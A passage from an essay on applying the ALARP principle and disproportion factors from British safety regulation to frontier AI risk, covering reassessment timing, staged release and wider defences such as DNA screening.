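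A regulator could also use disproportion factors above 10 for hazards that could cause mass deaths. British practice leaves some room for this, since ONR treats 10 as a starting point for high risks and expects a "very high" disproportion when a risk exceeds its limits. Raising the factor from 10 to 100 would change the decision on safeguards that cost between 10 and 100 times their estimated benefit, but it would not help when no further safeguard is available.

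Supporters of a higher factor would have to show that preventing a death in a catastrophe is worth more than preventing one in a smaller accident. They could argue that an epidemic overwhelms hospitals, so people also die of other causes. But that is partly a reason to include those deaths in the estimated toll. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE moved away from giving large accidents extra mathematical weight after research raised doubts about the practice.

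Developers could reassess the risk whenever a model's capabilities improve, without waiting for a fixed date. They would need to show that their tests detect dangerous improvements before attackers exploit them. That may be difficult because, according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Feakins and colleagues also object to leaving the assessment until a model is ready for release. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout design, not simply because the aircraft don't crash in tests. The first reassessment should therefore come before training, while the developer can still leave out dangerous data.

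Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while few people have access. The developer would have to show that the early stages reveal the dangers that matter. If a million monitored conversations contain no serious misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. Over a billion conversations, that would mean about 3,000 cases. Early users are also less likely to be attackers if the developer has vetted them. Staged release therefore helps find false positives and common jailbreaks, but it is a poor way to estimate the chance of a rare attack. It also works only if the developer can go back a stage, so publishing the weights would have to come last, if at all.

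Wider defences, such as faster vaccine production, screening of DNA orders and quicker repair of software flaws, would reduce the harm from each successful attack. In the example at the start of this section, they would have to cut that harm by 80% with every generation to keep the total risk steady. That pace would be hard to sustain for long, though a large improvement could delay the rise in risk by several years. Most of these defences are outside any one company's control, so ALARP would not require developers to provide them. Governments would have to pay for them or make the industry contribute. They may be worth the money even if developers' safeguards improve, because they also protect people against models with published weights and models from other countries.
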